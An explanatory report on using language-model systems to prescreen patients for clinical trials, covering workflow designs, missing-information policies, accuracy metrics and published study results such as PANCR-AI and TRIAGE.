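# AI-assisted clinical trial eligibility screening with human triage: accuracy, explanations and review workload

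## What is trial eligibility screening, and which part is given to AI?

Clinical trial eligibility screening means checking whether a patient may enter a study. Each trial has a protocol, the plan for running it, which lists inclusion criteria that a patient must meet and exclusion criteria, any one of which keeps the patient out. These criteria protect people whom the treatment might harm and limit the differences between participants. Cancer trials have many criteria. For *The Truth Is, We Must Miss Some*, La Rosa, Vaterkowski and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 people involved in recruitment for cancer trials in France, and one oncologist said a trial usually has 60.

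Hospitals have begun to use AI for one part of eligibility screening, reading existing records, to find more eligible patients. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) reports that fewer than 8% of eligible cancer patients enrol in a trial, but 55% to 80% of those whom staff identify and invite agree to take part. Trials therefore lose more eligible patients by failing to find them than through refusal.

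### From the medical record to enrolment

The process begins with prescreening, in which someone checks a patient's records against a trial's criteria before anyone contacts the patient. In the French hospitals that La Rosa and colleagues studied, the treating doctor usually takes the first look, during a consultation or at a tumour board, the meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The doctor has to remember which trials are open. "Our memory is not extensible," one oncologist told the researchers. If the patient looks suitable, a research coordinator (in France, a clinical research assistant) reads the whole record against every criterion, with help from the investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial. The French interviewees used "prescreening" only for the first look, but in its wider sense the word also covers the coordinator's reading, which also happens before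 anyone offers the patient the trial.

Armitage (2025), in *Pre‐Screening in Clinical Trials*, describes prescreening as an informal step that varies from site to site and that investigators seldom document. Armitage argues that staff also consider matters outside the protocol, such as travel time, language barriers or missed appointments, partly because sponsors often penalise a site when its candidates fail later on.

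Next, the doctor or a member of the study team contacts the patient and explains the trial, and a patient who wants to go ahead signs a consent form. Under the US National Institutes of Health's *Screening for Research Studies*, researchers may read existing records, scans and pathology reports before consent if an ethics board has approved the plan, but they must have consent before they draw blood or carry out full eligibility testing.

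Formal screening begins after the patient consents. The study team examines the patient, orders blood tests and scans, and decides whether the patient can enter the trial. Kern reports that about a quarter of the people who reach this stage do not qualify, and the rest enrol.

The AI systems in this report work at the prescreening stage. They use data already in the patient's record, so they cannot provide the result of a blood test that hasn't been done, and a patient they classify as eligible must still pass formal screening. Most of the French interviewees welcomed the prospect of automated prescreening, and all of them wanted the final review to stay manual.

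### One patient, four criteria

Take an invented trial of a new drug for metastatic breast cancer, meaning cancer that has spread from the breast to other organs. It has four criteria:

- The tumour is HER2-positive: its cells carry unusually large amounts of HER2, a protein that promotes growth.
- The patient's performance status is 0 or 1.
- The patient has had no radiotherapy in the past four weeks.
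- A blood test from the past 14 days shows creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, at or below 1.5 mg/dL.

Performance status measures how well a patient functions in daily life. On the *ECOG Performance Status Scale*, published by the cancer research group ECOG-ACRIN, 0 means fully active and 1 means able to walk about and do light work but not strenuous activity. A score of 4 means completely disabled, and 5 means dead.

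The invented patient, Anna, is 58. On 15 June her record looks like this:

| Criterion | Coded fields | Notes and reports |
|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive tumour | A diagnosis code for breast cancer, no HER2 result | 2021 breast biopsy: HER2-negative. Liver biopsy this April: HER2-positive |
| Performance status 0 or 1 | Empty | "Back at her desk half days, walks the dog, has given up running" |
| No radiotherapy in past four weeks | Empty | Letter: radiotherapy to the spine at another hospital, finished 4 May |
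| Recent creatinine test | 0.9 mg/dL, 8 June | Same result, repeated in a letter |

A coordinator who reads the notes will find that Anna meets all four criteria. A database query, which selects patients whose coded fields match set values, can confirm only her creatinine, because nobody coded her HER2 status, functioning or radiotherapy. If the query requires a match in every field, it drops Anna, which is a false exclusion (an eligible patient judged ineligible). If it lets empty fields pass, it keeps Anna and everyone else with the same fields missing. Many of those patients will be false inclusions (ineligible patients judged eligible).

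Real records have the same gaps. Lamé, El Mejdani and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Cancer Patient Performance Status Documentation*, searched the files of 68,479 patients with a new cancer diagnosis at public hospitals in and around Paris, where performance status was recorded only in free text. They found a score for 41% of all patients and 57% of those with breast cancer. Doctors seemed to record scores more often for patients in poor condition, which suggests that the fitter patients many trials want are more likely to lack one. A doctor may have assessed a patient without recording a score, and simply noted that the patient was in good overall condition. *Harnessing explainable artificial intelligence for patient-to-clinical-trial matching* describes a program whose developers had to write rules that turned phrases such as "doing well" or "wheelchair bound" into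 a range of scores.

Radiotherapy raises a different difficulty, since an empty field may mean either that the patient had none or that another hospital gave it. *Real-World Treatment Patterns and Clinical Outcomes among Patients Receiving CDK4/6 Inhibitors* describes a Canadian hospital whose breast cancer patients received radiotherapy elsewhere and whose own records captured it inconsistently. HER2 status can change with a new biopsy, and human reviewers make mistakes with it too. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening*, found that reviewers had marked HER2 as unknown when the result was in the record, or had missed a change after later testing.

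How many eligibility criteria a query can check depends on the field of medicine. Meystre, Heider and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting an automated clinical trial eligibility surveillance and provider alert system*, cite an experiment with breast cancer trials in which 96% of the information on eligibility criteria appeared only in narrative text. By contrast, *The value of structured data elements from electronic health records*, which covers 228 British primary care studies, reports that coded data could probably address 74% of the criteria. But coded data could address every criterion in only 14% of the studies, and a single unresolved criterion leaves the patient's eligibility undecided.

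Programs that process clinical notes are older than today's language models. In *Increasing the efficiency of trial-patient matching*, Ni, Wright and colleagues (2015) matched medical terms in trial descriptions against terms in the records of 215 young cancer patients, and cut the number an oncologist would have to review per trial from 163 to 24. Without anyone correcting its data first, IBM's Watson for Clinical Trial Matching, which Haddad and colleagues tested, found 81% of the patients human reviewers had judged eligible, though the test involved only four attributes of the patient and tumour. Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025) point out in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* that the early rule-based systems often did not work for other hospitals, patient groups or protocols.

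A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the likely next word. With further training, it can follow instructions in ordinary language. Without anyone writing rules for interpreting mentions of desks or dogs, a user can give it Anna's notes and the criterion "performance status 0 or 1" and get back a verdict with reasons. The text is just as fluent when the verdict is wrong.

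### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the AI assesses each patient-trial pair (one patient against one trial) and no human checks its verdict. Researchers use this set-up to find out how good a model is. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, for example, compares three language models with human reviewers on 341 pairs from 85 patients.

In other hospitals, a person reviews every chart with the AI's help and decides each case. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised evaluation of AI as an aid to prescreening staff. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployment of TrialGPT 2.0 to match patients to trials, where clinicians also make the final decision. One reason for this, besides accuracy,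 is that a patient may be eligible for a trial that a good doctor would still not recommend, for example because it is purely diagnostic or conflicts with the treatment plan.

The third arrangement is triage, in which the AI settles the clear cases and a person reviews the rest. MSK-MATCH, a breast cancer system, works this way (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025, *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*). Automatic resolution means closing a case on the AI's decision without human review. Coverage is the share of cases closed this way.

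Who could catch a mistake depends on how the work is divided between the AI and the coordinator. Suppose the model relies on Anna's 2021 biopsy and classifies her as HER2-negative. If the AI works alone, she is left out of the trial. If a coordinator reviews every chart, the coordinator could notice the April report. Under triage, a coordinator reviews her chart only if the case is considered unclear, and it may well be considered clear because the old report is unambiguous, even though it is out of date.

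### How researchers measure accuracy

Researchers test a system against a reference standard, the human judgement that they treat as correct. Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients whom the system judges eligible, so every false exclusion lowers it. Specificity is the share of ineligible patients whom the system judges ineligible, so every false inclusion lowers it. A coordinator with a list of flagged patients will care more about positive predictive value, the share of listed patients who are eligible.

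Unlike sensitivity and specificity, which for practical purposes stay the same, positive predictive value depends on how common eligible patients are. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains this dependence for diagnostic tests, and the effect is large in trial screening. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are eligible and that a system has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On average it flags 47.5 of the 50 eligible patients and 47.5 of the 950 ineligible ones, so its positive predictive value is 50%.

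| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Rejected by the system | 2.5 | 902.5 | 905 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only half of the flagged patients are eligible. In general, where *p* is the proportion of patients who are eligible,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If 500 of the 1,000 were eligible, the same system would have a positive predictive value of 95%. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives a similar example of a medical test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 82% when 50% of people have the condition, but 19% when 5% do. A study that tests a system on a pool rich in eligible patients can therefore report a much higher positive predictive value than a hospital would get.

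Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when eligible patients are rare. In the example it is 95%, but a program that rejected all 1,000 patients would also score 95%. The 905 rejected patients include 2.5 eligible people on average, or one in 362, so someone who spot-checked 50 rejected charts would most likely find no mistakes.

These figures depend on the reference standard. Ni and colleagues first counted a match as correct if the patient had enrolled, and by that measure 12.6% of the patients their program flagged were correct matches. But eligible patients do not always enrol. When an oncologist read the charts behind 76 of the program's suggestions, the share counted as correct in that sample rose from 38% to 45%.

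Human reviewers also disagree with one another, and researchers usually report how much with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected if reviewers judged charts at random. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the general form as κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and *p*ₑ the proportion expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two coordinators each find 50 of the 1,000 patients eligible and agree on 950 verdicts, their observed agreement is 95%. But because nearly all the patients are ineligible, chance alone would give agreement of 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47.

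Agreement between the human reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.83 in the pancreatic cancer comparison. At the Mayo Clinic, two coordinators reread 38 of the charts, and their kappas with the original review, which was the reference standard for Watson, were 0.60 and 0.77. Among the patients whose data nobody had corrected beforehand, Watson included seven whom the reference standard excluded, and specialists attributed five of these discrepancies to human mistakes. They attributed only two of its 18 apparent false exclusions to the reviewers.

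## How does a language model turn clinical notes into an eligibility decision?

Most systems work in five steps. Software gathers the patient's notes, splits the protocol into individual criteria and finds the passages relevant to each one. A language model then labels each criterion as met, not met or unknown, and a rule combines the labels into one decision. Some designs merge or skip steps.

### From notes to labels

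The model can use only the documents that the software gathers. *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of TrialGPT, the open-source predecessor of TrialGPT 2.0, adapted to run on the hospital's own computers at UT Health San Antonio. The software gathers only progress notes, the clinician's accounts of each visit. Anna's radiotherapy appears in a letter from another hospital, so this system would miss it unless her own doctor had mentioned it in a progress note. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Kentucky system in which the model summarizes the record under 14 headings, such as biomarkers and treatment history. The later steps work from that summary, so they miss any detail the model leaves out. This example assumes that the software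 gathers all of Anna's documents.

The next step is to break down the protocol. A single sentence may contain several conditions, and a trial with several groups of participants may set different criteria for each. *SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a separate list for each group and turn exclusion criteria into requirements, so that "radiotherapy in the past four weeks" becomes "no radiotherapy in the past four weeks". The model then spells out every "and" and "or" and breaks the text into sentences that make sense on their own. Anna's creatinine criterion, for example, splits into two checks, one on the value and one on the date. *SATIR* works in stages because a single pass produced too many errors. Shorter criteria may also be easier to judge, since the models in *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* disagreed with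 human reviewers more often on longer ones.

The model then needs the relevant text. If the record fits into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, the software can supply all of it. The model used in Kentucky, DeepSeek-R1, takes about 100,000 words. The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches the record and gives the model only the passages it finds. The search program converts each passage and each criterion into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then measures how close a passage *n* is to a criterion *c* by their cosine similarity:

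similarity = (**v**ₙ · **v**𝒸) / (‖**v**ₙ‖ ‖**v**𝒸‖).

Li, Xiao and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic add up each passage's similarity to all the trial's criteria and keep the four passages with the highest totals (*Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling*, 2026).

Anna's record shows how retrieval can go wrong. A search for "HER2-positive tumour" should find both biopsy reports, but the similarity score ignores dates, so if only one report fits, it may be the one from 2021. The sentence about her desk and her dog shares no words with "performance status", so it may rank low. Giving the model the whole record avoids both problems, but the model must then find the relevant lines in the full text.

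For each criterion, the model returns a label and a reason. Abdallah, Nakken and colleagues built TrialMatchAI from open models (*TrialMatchAI*, 2025). It labels each inclusion criterion "met", "not met", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and must justify the label from the text supplied. Experts checked 950 of its labels on synthetic patients. For inclusion criteria, they accepted 88.8% of the "met" labels, 91.1% of the "not met" labels and 94.2% of the "unclear" labels.

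If every step works, Anna's labels look like this:

| Criterion | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive tumour | Liver biopsy, April: HER2-positive. This replaces the 2021 result | Met |
| Performance status 0 or 1 | "Back at her desk half days, walks the dog, has given up running" | Met, by inference |
| No radiotherapy in past four weeks | Letter: finished 4 May, six weeks before 15 June | Met |
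| Recent creatinine test | 0.9 mg/dL on 8 June, seven days earlier | Met |

Performance status is the doubtful criterion. The patient does desk work for half days and walks but does not run, which fits a score of 1, but nobody recorded a score. If the instructions allow only recorded scores, the correct label is "unknown".

### Combining the labels

With four criteria met, any sensible rule accepts Anna. With three met and one unknown, the decision depends on the rule:

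| Rule | Decision on Anna |
|---|---|
| Every inclusion criterion must be shown to be met | Ineligible |
| No criterion may be shown to fail | Eligible |
| Most criteria must be met | Eligible |
| Any unknown criterion goes to a person | Undecided |

In the survey *Cohort Discovery*, Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) write a protocol's logic as a formula. A patient who matches any exclusion criterion is ineligible, a patient who fails any inclusion criterion is irrelevant to the trial, and everyone else is eligible. The formula assumes that each criterion either matches or doesn't, so whoever builds the system has to decide how to count a criterion whose status is unknown.

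*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compares four ways of turning TrialGPT's labels into a decision: the strict rule, a majority rule, TrialGPT's own scoring formula with a cutoff, and the permissive rule, which accepts a patient unless a criterion is shown to fail. The permissive rule agreed best with the reference labels. Another system the researchers tested could answer "might be eligible", and it also did better when they counted that answer as eligible. The patients were synthetic and their descriptions short, so most criteria went unmentioned and a strict rule would have rejected many patients for that reason alone. The permissive rule's advantage may be smaller with full hospital records. It also depends on the model. With the permissive rule, GPT-4o's labels gave 77% accuracy, but those from the newer GPT-4.1 gave only 59%.

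Other systems calculate a score. TrialMatchAI leaves out criteria marked "unclear" or "irrelevant", averages the remaining inclusion and exclusion criteria separately, and takes the mean of the two averages. If each satisfied criterion counts +1 and each failed one −1, a patient who meets every inclusion criterion but violates one of ten exclusion criteria gets (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. That is close to the maximum of 1, although the protocol bars the patient from the trial. This does little harm when the score only ranks trials for a doctor to look at, as in TrialMatchAI, but it would be unsafe to use the score to close cases.

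In San Antonio, the software scores each visit separately, combines the scores for the patient, and counts a total of 2 or more as a match. It missed two eligible patients, who both scored about 1.7. Scoring by visit could also work against someone like Anna, whose HER2 result dates from April and whose radiotherapy ended in May, because there may be no single note that shows she qualifies.

In TrialGPT 2.0, the model assesses the whole trial at once, with no separate combining step, and gives a fit score from 0 to 100. The software then sorts trials into "Highly Recommended" (above 90), "Possible Match" (80 to 90) and "Low Fit" (below 80).

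### When the record is silent

The missing-information policy is the rule for handling a criterion when the patient's record has no information about it. This policy often determines the eligibility decision because records often lack the needed information. Li and colleagues searched the data of 364 screened patients for the information that five dementia trials required. Their searches found age and sex for every patient, but no cognitive or genetic test results for any of them. A system that relied on those searches and required proof of every criterion would have rejected every patient for any trial that required such a test.

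*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* traces the causes of all 59 errors that its own system, VERDICT, made on 363 patient-trial pairs. In 31 of them, VERDICT interpreted the criterion correctly but treated missing information differently from the people who made the reference labels. Only ten came from misreading a criterion. The benchmark never states how to treat missing information, so a system's accuracy on it partly measures whether the system happens to treat missing information the way the assessors did.

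When a record doesn't mention a fact, counting the criterion as failed produces false exclusions, and counting it as met produces false inclusions. Zhou and colleagues choose based on how important the fact is. They assume that doctors write down anything important, so they treat a major condition as absent if the record doesn't mention it. They leave less important facts undecided. This is close to how a coordinator reads a chart, and it is surely right for a heart transplant. It is less safe for treatment at another hospital. Without the letter, the system might assume that Anna had no radiotherapy and label the criterion "met". That would be correct only because her treatment ended six weeks ago. If it had ended last week, the same assumption would have led to a false inclusion.

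Other systems allow for missing information. Under Fang and colleagues' policy, missing information that staff could normally obtain during screening lowers TrialGPT 2.0's confidence in its assessment but doesn't automatically make the patient ineligible. This suits Anna's performance status, which a doctor could determine by talking to her. The Kentucky system has four possible outcomes: "Eligible Now", "Could Be Eligible in Future", "Not Eligible" and "Need More Information". But such middle categories are hard to apply consistently. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, TrialGPT 2.0 matched a consensus of clinicians on 103 of 118 "Highly Recommended" pairs and 671 of 723 "Low Fit" pairs, but on only 27 of 59 pairs in the middle category, where more information or a change in the patient's condition could alter the answer.

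Writing the policy into the prompt, the instructions given to the model, does not ensure that the model applies it. The VERDICT researchers tested two prompted systems, each with GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. When the prompt stated no policy, 63% to 70% of decisions agreed with the policy the researchers had in mind. When the prompt included the policy, agreement was about the same, at 65% to 68%. It rose to between 71% and 81% when the researchers applied the policy to each criterion beforehand and left the model only the final decision. Ordinary software can make that final decision the same way every time, and VERDICT uses a logic solver for it.

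### How criterion errors add up

Suppose that a trial has 20 criteria, that the model labels each one correctly 98% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The probability that all 20 labels are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so a third of patients have at least one wrong label. With 99% accuracy per criterion, all the labels are right for 82% of patients, and with 95% for only 36%.

The decision can still be right when a label is wrong. If the system accepts only patients with no criterion shown to fail, it accepts a patient who fails three criteria only when it misses all three failures, which happens less than once in 100,000 cases. It accepts a patient who fails just one criterion only when it misses that failure and labels the other 19 correctly, a probability of 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or 1.4%.

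One criterion wrongly labelled "not met" is enough to reject an eligible patient. If all the errors are of this kind, a system with 98% accuracy on each of 20 criteria rejects 33% of eligible patients. Its sensitivity is then only 67%, although its specificity is at least 98.6%. The permissive rule helps if some of the errors are "unknown" labels. If half are, it accepts 82% (0.99²⁰) of eligible patients, while a rule that requires proof of every criterion still accepts only 67%.

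Real errors are rarely independent. A model that relies on Anna's 2021 biopsy will mislabel every criterion that depends on HER2. This concentrates errors in fewer patients, so more than 67% of patients would have all their labels correct. In practice, accuracy still drops from the criterion level to the patient level. Ghosh and colleagues cite a system that Yuan and colleagues tested on six stroke trials in 2023. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.91 for single criteria and 0.81 for whole trials.

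A model is more likely to label all of a patient's criteria correctly when there are fewer criteria and it labels each one more accurately. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, a review article, reports that RECTIFIER, a retrieval-based system tested on a heart failure trial, labelled each of 13 criteria with 97.9% to 100% accuracy. Even if accuracy were only 97.9% for every criterion and errors were independent, all 13 labels would be right for 76% of patients.

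### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Some developers prompt a large general model hosted by a company, while others run smaller open models inside the hospital so that patient records never leave it. Li and colleagues use a language model only to turn retrieved text into numbers for a simple classifier. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) skips the criterion labels and scores each patient-trial pair in one pass.

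| Design | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model: GPT-4.1 in TrialGPT 2.0 (Fang and colleagues) | 900 pairs: 100 cancer patients, nine trials each | Same category as the clinicians' consensus for 89.0% of pairs |
| Local open model: Mistral 7B (Syed and colleagues) | 149 patients and one trial; 11 eligible | Found 9 of the 11; wrongly flagged 3 of 138 ineligible patients |
| Local open models with extra training: TrialMatchAI (Abdallah and colleagues) | 52 cancer patients, 217 trials | For 92%, the top 20 suggestions included a trial that doctors had chosen for them |
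| Lightweight retrieval: four passages and a classifier (Li and colleagues) | Five dementia trials at the Mayo Clinic; four public benchmarks | Comparable to or better than TrialGPT on the benchmarks; much worse on trials absent from training |
| One-pass score: TrialJev, in two versions (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 6,975 pairs from 50 synthetic patients | 80.97% and 81.84% of pairs correct |

The designs can't be ranked by these results, because the tests differ in difficulty. A program that called every pair "Low Fit" would have scored 80% on Fang and colleagues' data, and one that rejected every patient in the San Antonio test would have been right 93% of the time. Always answering "eligible" scores only 56.47% on TrialJev's test set.

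The software around a general model can matter more than how recent the model is. Fang and colleagues worked with NIH investigators to write 126 synthetic cases, each designed to fit one of 1,373 trials. TrialGPT 2.0, running on GPT-4.1, ranked the intended trial in its top ten for 70% of cases. The much newer ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking, used without a specialised pipeline, did so for 43%. TrialGPT 2.0 tended to read criteria too literally. One trial required that patients had not yet been treated, and TrialGPT 2.0 rejected a patient whose record showed earlier chemotherapy. Doctors recognised that the chemotherapy had followed a misdiagnosis and that the lung tumour was effectively untreated.

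A small local model does not necessarily find fewer eligible patients than a larger one. In the pancreatic cancer comparison, the open Mistral 7B had a sensitivity of 92.2%, compared with 83.9% for GPT-4.5 and 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In San Antonio, Syed and colleagues compared their system with a human screener on 55 patients whom the system had scored as moderate or strong candidates. The screener found 4 of the 11 eligible patients and the system found 9, but with so few eligible patients, the system's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 52% to 95%. The system wrongly included three patients. Two had Lewy body disease, which it mistook for psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease, and the third had a recent heart problem that the protocol listed as a safety exclusion. The TrialMatchAI result comes from a favourable sample. Abdallah and colleagues chose the 52 patients from a group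 of 947 because their data overlapped well with the criteria of their assigned trials.

Lightweight retrieval at the Mayo Clinic reduces the text the model must process. It also changes the model's task, because a classifier learns from past patients which patterns go with eligibility. With clinical notes, the classifier worked much better when the researchers also retrained the language model on the task. When they left one trial out of the training data, performance on that trial fell sharply, then recovered as they added more of its patients back, but a hospital opening a new trial has no such patients to train on.

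TrialJev also learns from examples. Its input is a patient description, the trial text, a question about eligibility and two possible answers, "eligible" and "excluded". The model processes all of this once and writes nothing. A small added component compares the model's internal state at the point of decision, *h*_d, with its state at the end of each answer, *h*ᵢ. Answer *i* gets the score

*s*ᵢ = *k*(*h*ᵢ) · *q*(*h*_d) / √256,

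where *k* and *q* are transformations learned in training that turn each state into 256 numbers. The program then converts the two scores into proportions that add up to 1. One pair takes about 178 milliseconds.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared TrialJev with three ways of making the same two models write their answers. Models trained on the same data to write a one-word verdict reached 79.87% and 79.93% accuracy, about the same as TrialJev, but took more than two and a half times as long. Without this training, the one-word verdicts were right for 72.89% and 61.66% of pairs. On a subset of 200 pairs, models without this training that had to explain before answering were 17.5 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than TrialJev. This last comparison is weak evidence about the value of reasoning, because the researchers capped the length of the answers and many ended before reaching a verdict.

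TrialJev is fast, but it doesn't explain its scores, so a coordinator can't see which criterion Anna failed or which passage to check. It also has no separate setting for how to treat missing information, so it can only have learned that policy from its training labels. The test was easier than hospital work because the patient descriptions were typically about a hundred words long and every trial was already relevant to the patient. Ibrahim and colleagues propose using the scores to decide which pairs to examine first, with a clinician or a model that explains its decisions reviewing the highest-ranked and uncertain ones. They warn against using a low score to exclude a patient from clinical review.

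## How accurate is the AI alone when checked against human reviewers?

In four tests on real patients published between 2024 and 2026, systems built on language models found 78% to 92% of the cases that the reference standard counted as eligible and rejected 92% to 99% of the ineligible ones. No human corrected the systems' verdicts. The percentages depend a good deal on how the researchers established the right answers and which patients they checked.

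### Where the right answers come from

The most careful way to build a reference standard is to have two people judge every case without seeing each other's verdicts, and to bring in a third when they disagree. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* describes a French study, PANCR-AI, that used this method. The method cannot correct for information missing from the documents. If the reviewers and the model had all read a summary that left out Anna's April biopsy, they would all have rejected her, and the model's rejection would have counted as correct.

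In San Antonio, two reviewers judged each patient and the trial's principal investigator settled their disagreements. The investigator was also the patients' own doctor, as Syed and colleagues note, and knew the cases well. That probably made the reference standard more accurate, but some of the model's apparent errors may concern facts missing from the progress notes it read.

Expert time is expensive, so some teams have research coordinators judge only a sample. Jai Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with TRIAGE, a system for cancer trials. In this test, TRIAGE judged every pair itself and passed none to a person. The coordinators reviewed 1,770 decisions on single criteria and agreed with TRIAGE on 93.1%. Reviewers then rechecked some of the disagreements and sided with TRIAGE in 10 of 25, and agreement rose to 94.2%. Rechecking disagreements corrects human mistakes, but it can only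 raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecks the decisions on which the coordinator and the AI made the same mistake.

Actual enrolment is the easiest standard to obtain because hospitals already record it, but it misses most eligible patients. In the 12 trials that PANCR-AI covered, the hospital recorded 32 enrolments, while the oncologists judged 180 patient-trial pairs eligible. One trial had 33 candidate patients and enrolled none of them. A patient may qualify for three trials and enter only one, so a perfect system would be marked wrong on the other two. Enrolment also leaves out the eligible patients nobody noticed, whom hospitals most want the AI to find.

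Doctors' decisions about where to send a patient have a similar weakness. ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI may be key to streamline patient allocation to clinical trials* describes a test on 108 patients at a unit for early-stage drug trials. Of the AI's 47 matches, 41 were correct. The AI and the experts disagreed mainly because of outside constraints, such as whether a trial had a free place, and incomplete referral data.

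Many studies take their labels from public benchmarks. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of trial matching with language models, and 16 relied on synthetic or public data. Several of these collections, such as those from the yearly TREC exercises, were built to test how well search engines rank relevant trials. A trial can be a good search result for a patient who does not qualify for it. Language models may also have memorised public data during training. Morrison and colleagues point to one study that trained its system on the 2021 and 2022 TREC collections and tested it on the 2023 one, which includes data from earlier years.

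Labels are also not always independent of the system being tested. Kern evaluated TrialTriage on synthetic cases whose labels followed the same protocol rules as the system's rule engine. Kern therefore treats the results as a proof of concept, not as evidence of how the system would perform in a clinic.

### Blinded review of every pair

PANCR-AI took place at a cancer centre in Nancy. The researchers identified 141 patients from 2018 to 2023, then dropped 46 who had no usable tumour board report from before treatment and 10 with a different type of tumour. They paired each of the remaining 85 patients with every pancreatic cancer trial open at the time of the tumour board, which gave 341 pairs. Oncologists who had not treated the patients read the anonymised reports and judged each criterion. Three language models received the same reports and instructions.

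Two design choices made the task easier than reading a full chart. The researchers removed criteria that tumour board reports do not cover, such as those on biological samples, life expectancy, contraception and consent, which left fewer than half of the trials' inclusion criteria. They also counted missing or contradictory information in the patient's favour. "Eligible" in this study therefore means that nothing in a short summary ruled the patient out. By that standard, 180 pairs were eligible and 161 were not.

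| Model | Eligible pairs found, of 180 | Sensitivity | Ineligible pairs rejected, of 161 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 151 | 83.9% | 148 | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 150 | 83.3% | 149 | 92.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 166 | 92.2% | 149 | 92.6% |

(The published table has the headings for false positives and false negatives the wrong way round. The counts above are the ones that fit its percentages.)

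Mistral 7B's lead in sensitivity over the other two models was statistically significant. This is surprising because Morrison and colleagues found that GPT-4 consistently did better than open models in direct comparisons. The PANCR-AI researchers suggest that Mistral's training on French text helped it with French reports. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact ranking matters little.

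Models and oncologists disagreed more often on longer criteria, even after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. The models also did poorly with past medical events that still mattered and with recent conditions that had resolved. A criterion that excludes "active infection", for example, requires the reader to decide whether last month's pneumonia is over. The models had few problems with age, pregnancy, the patient's own history of cancer and the location of metastases.

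The oncologists' kappa of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, of 0.81 to 0.84. That is too narrow for 341 pairs, so the researchers probably calculated kappa over the roughly 5,100 judgements on single criteria. The models' intervals, such as 88.3% to 96.1% for Mistral's sensitivity, are too narrow because they were calculated as if every pair were independent. Each patient appears in about four pairs, so a misleading sentence in one report can cause errors in all of them.

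In a study where more than half of all pairs were eligible, about 93% of the pairs that Mistral accepted were eligible. If only 5% of all pairs had been eligible, this share, called the positive predictive value, would have been 40%.

### What a match threshold gives up

TRIAGE scores each patient-trial pair and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold. Patel's team built it with 4,094 pairs from the records of 628 cancer patients and 148 trials. The test set had 820 pairs from 26 trials and 198 patients with breast, lung or pancreatic cancer. Unlike PANCR-AI, this test used full protocols and patients' records over time. Coordinators reviewed a stratified random sample of 100 pairs.

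At a threshold of 0.40, which the team had fixed before the test, TRIAGE had a sensitivity of 78.3% and a specificity of 98.5%. Its positive predictive value was 92.6%, and its negative predictive value, the share of rejected pairs that were ineligible, was 94.8%. TRIAGE therefore rarely proposed an ineligible pair, but it missed more than one in five eligible pairs.

Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raised sensitivity to 98.7% and reduced specificity only to 97.6%. When the team presented the study at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, it also gave results for a threshold of 0.62, where sensitivity was 39.3% and specificity 100%. The predictive values imply that about a fifth of the pairs were eligible. For 1,000 such pairs, 200 of them eligible, the thresholds work out like this:

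| Threshold | Eligible pairs found | Eligible pairs missed | Ineligible pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 197 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.40 | 157 | 43 | 12 |
| 0.62 | 79 | 121 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.13 finds 40 more eligible pairs and adds only seven wrong ones. This is a very good tradeoff for prescreening, since a person can reject a wrong suggestion within minutes, while a patient whom the system rejects may never hear of the trial. But the team seems to have picked 0.13 because it did well on the test data. A threshold chosen that way usually does worse on new patients, so 98.7% is probably too optimistic, and 78.3% is the fairer estimate of how TRIAGE would perform with a threshold chosen in advance.

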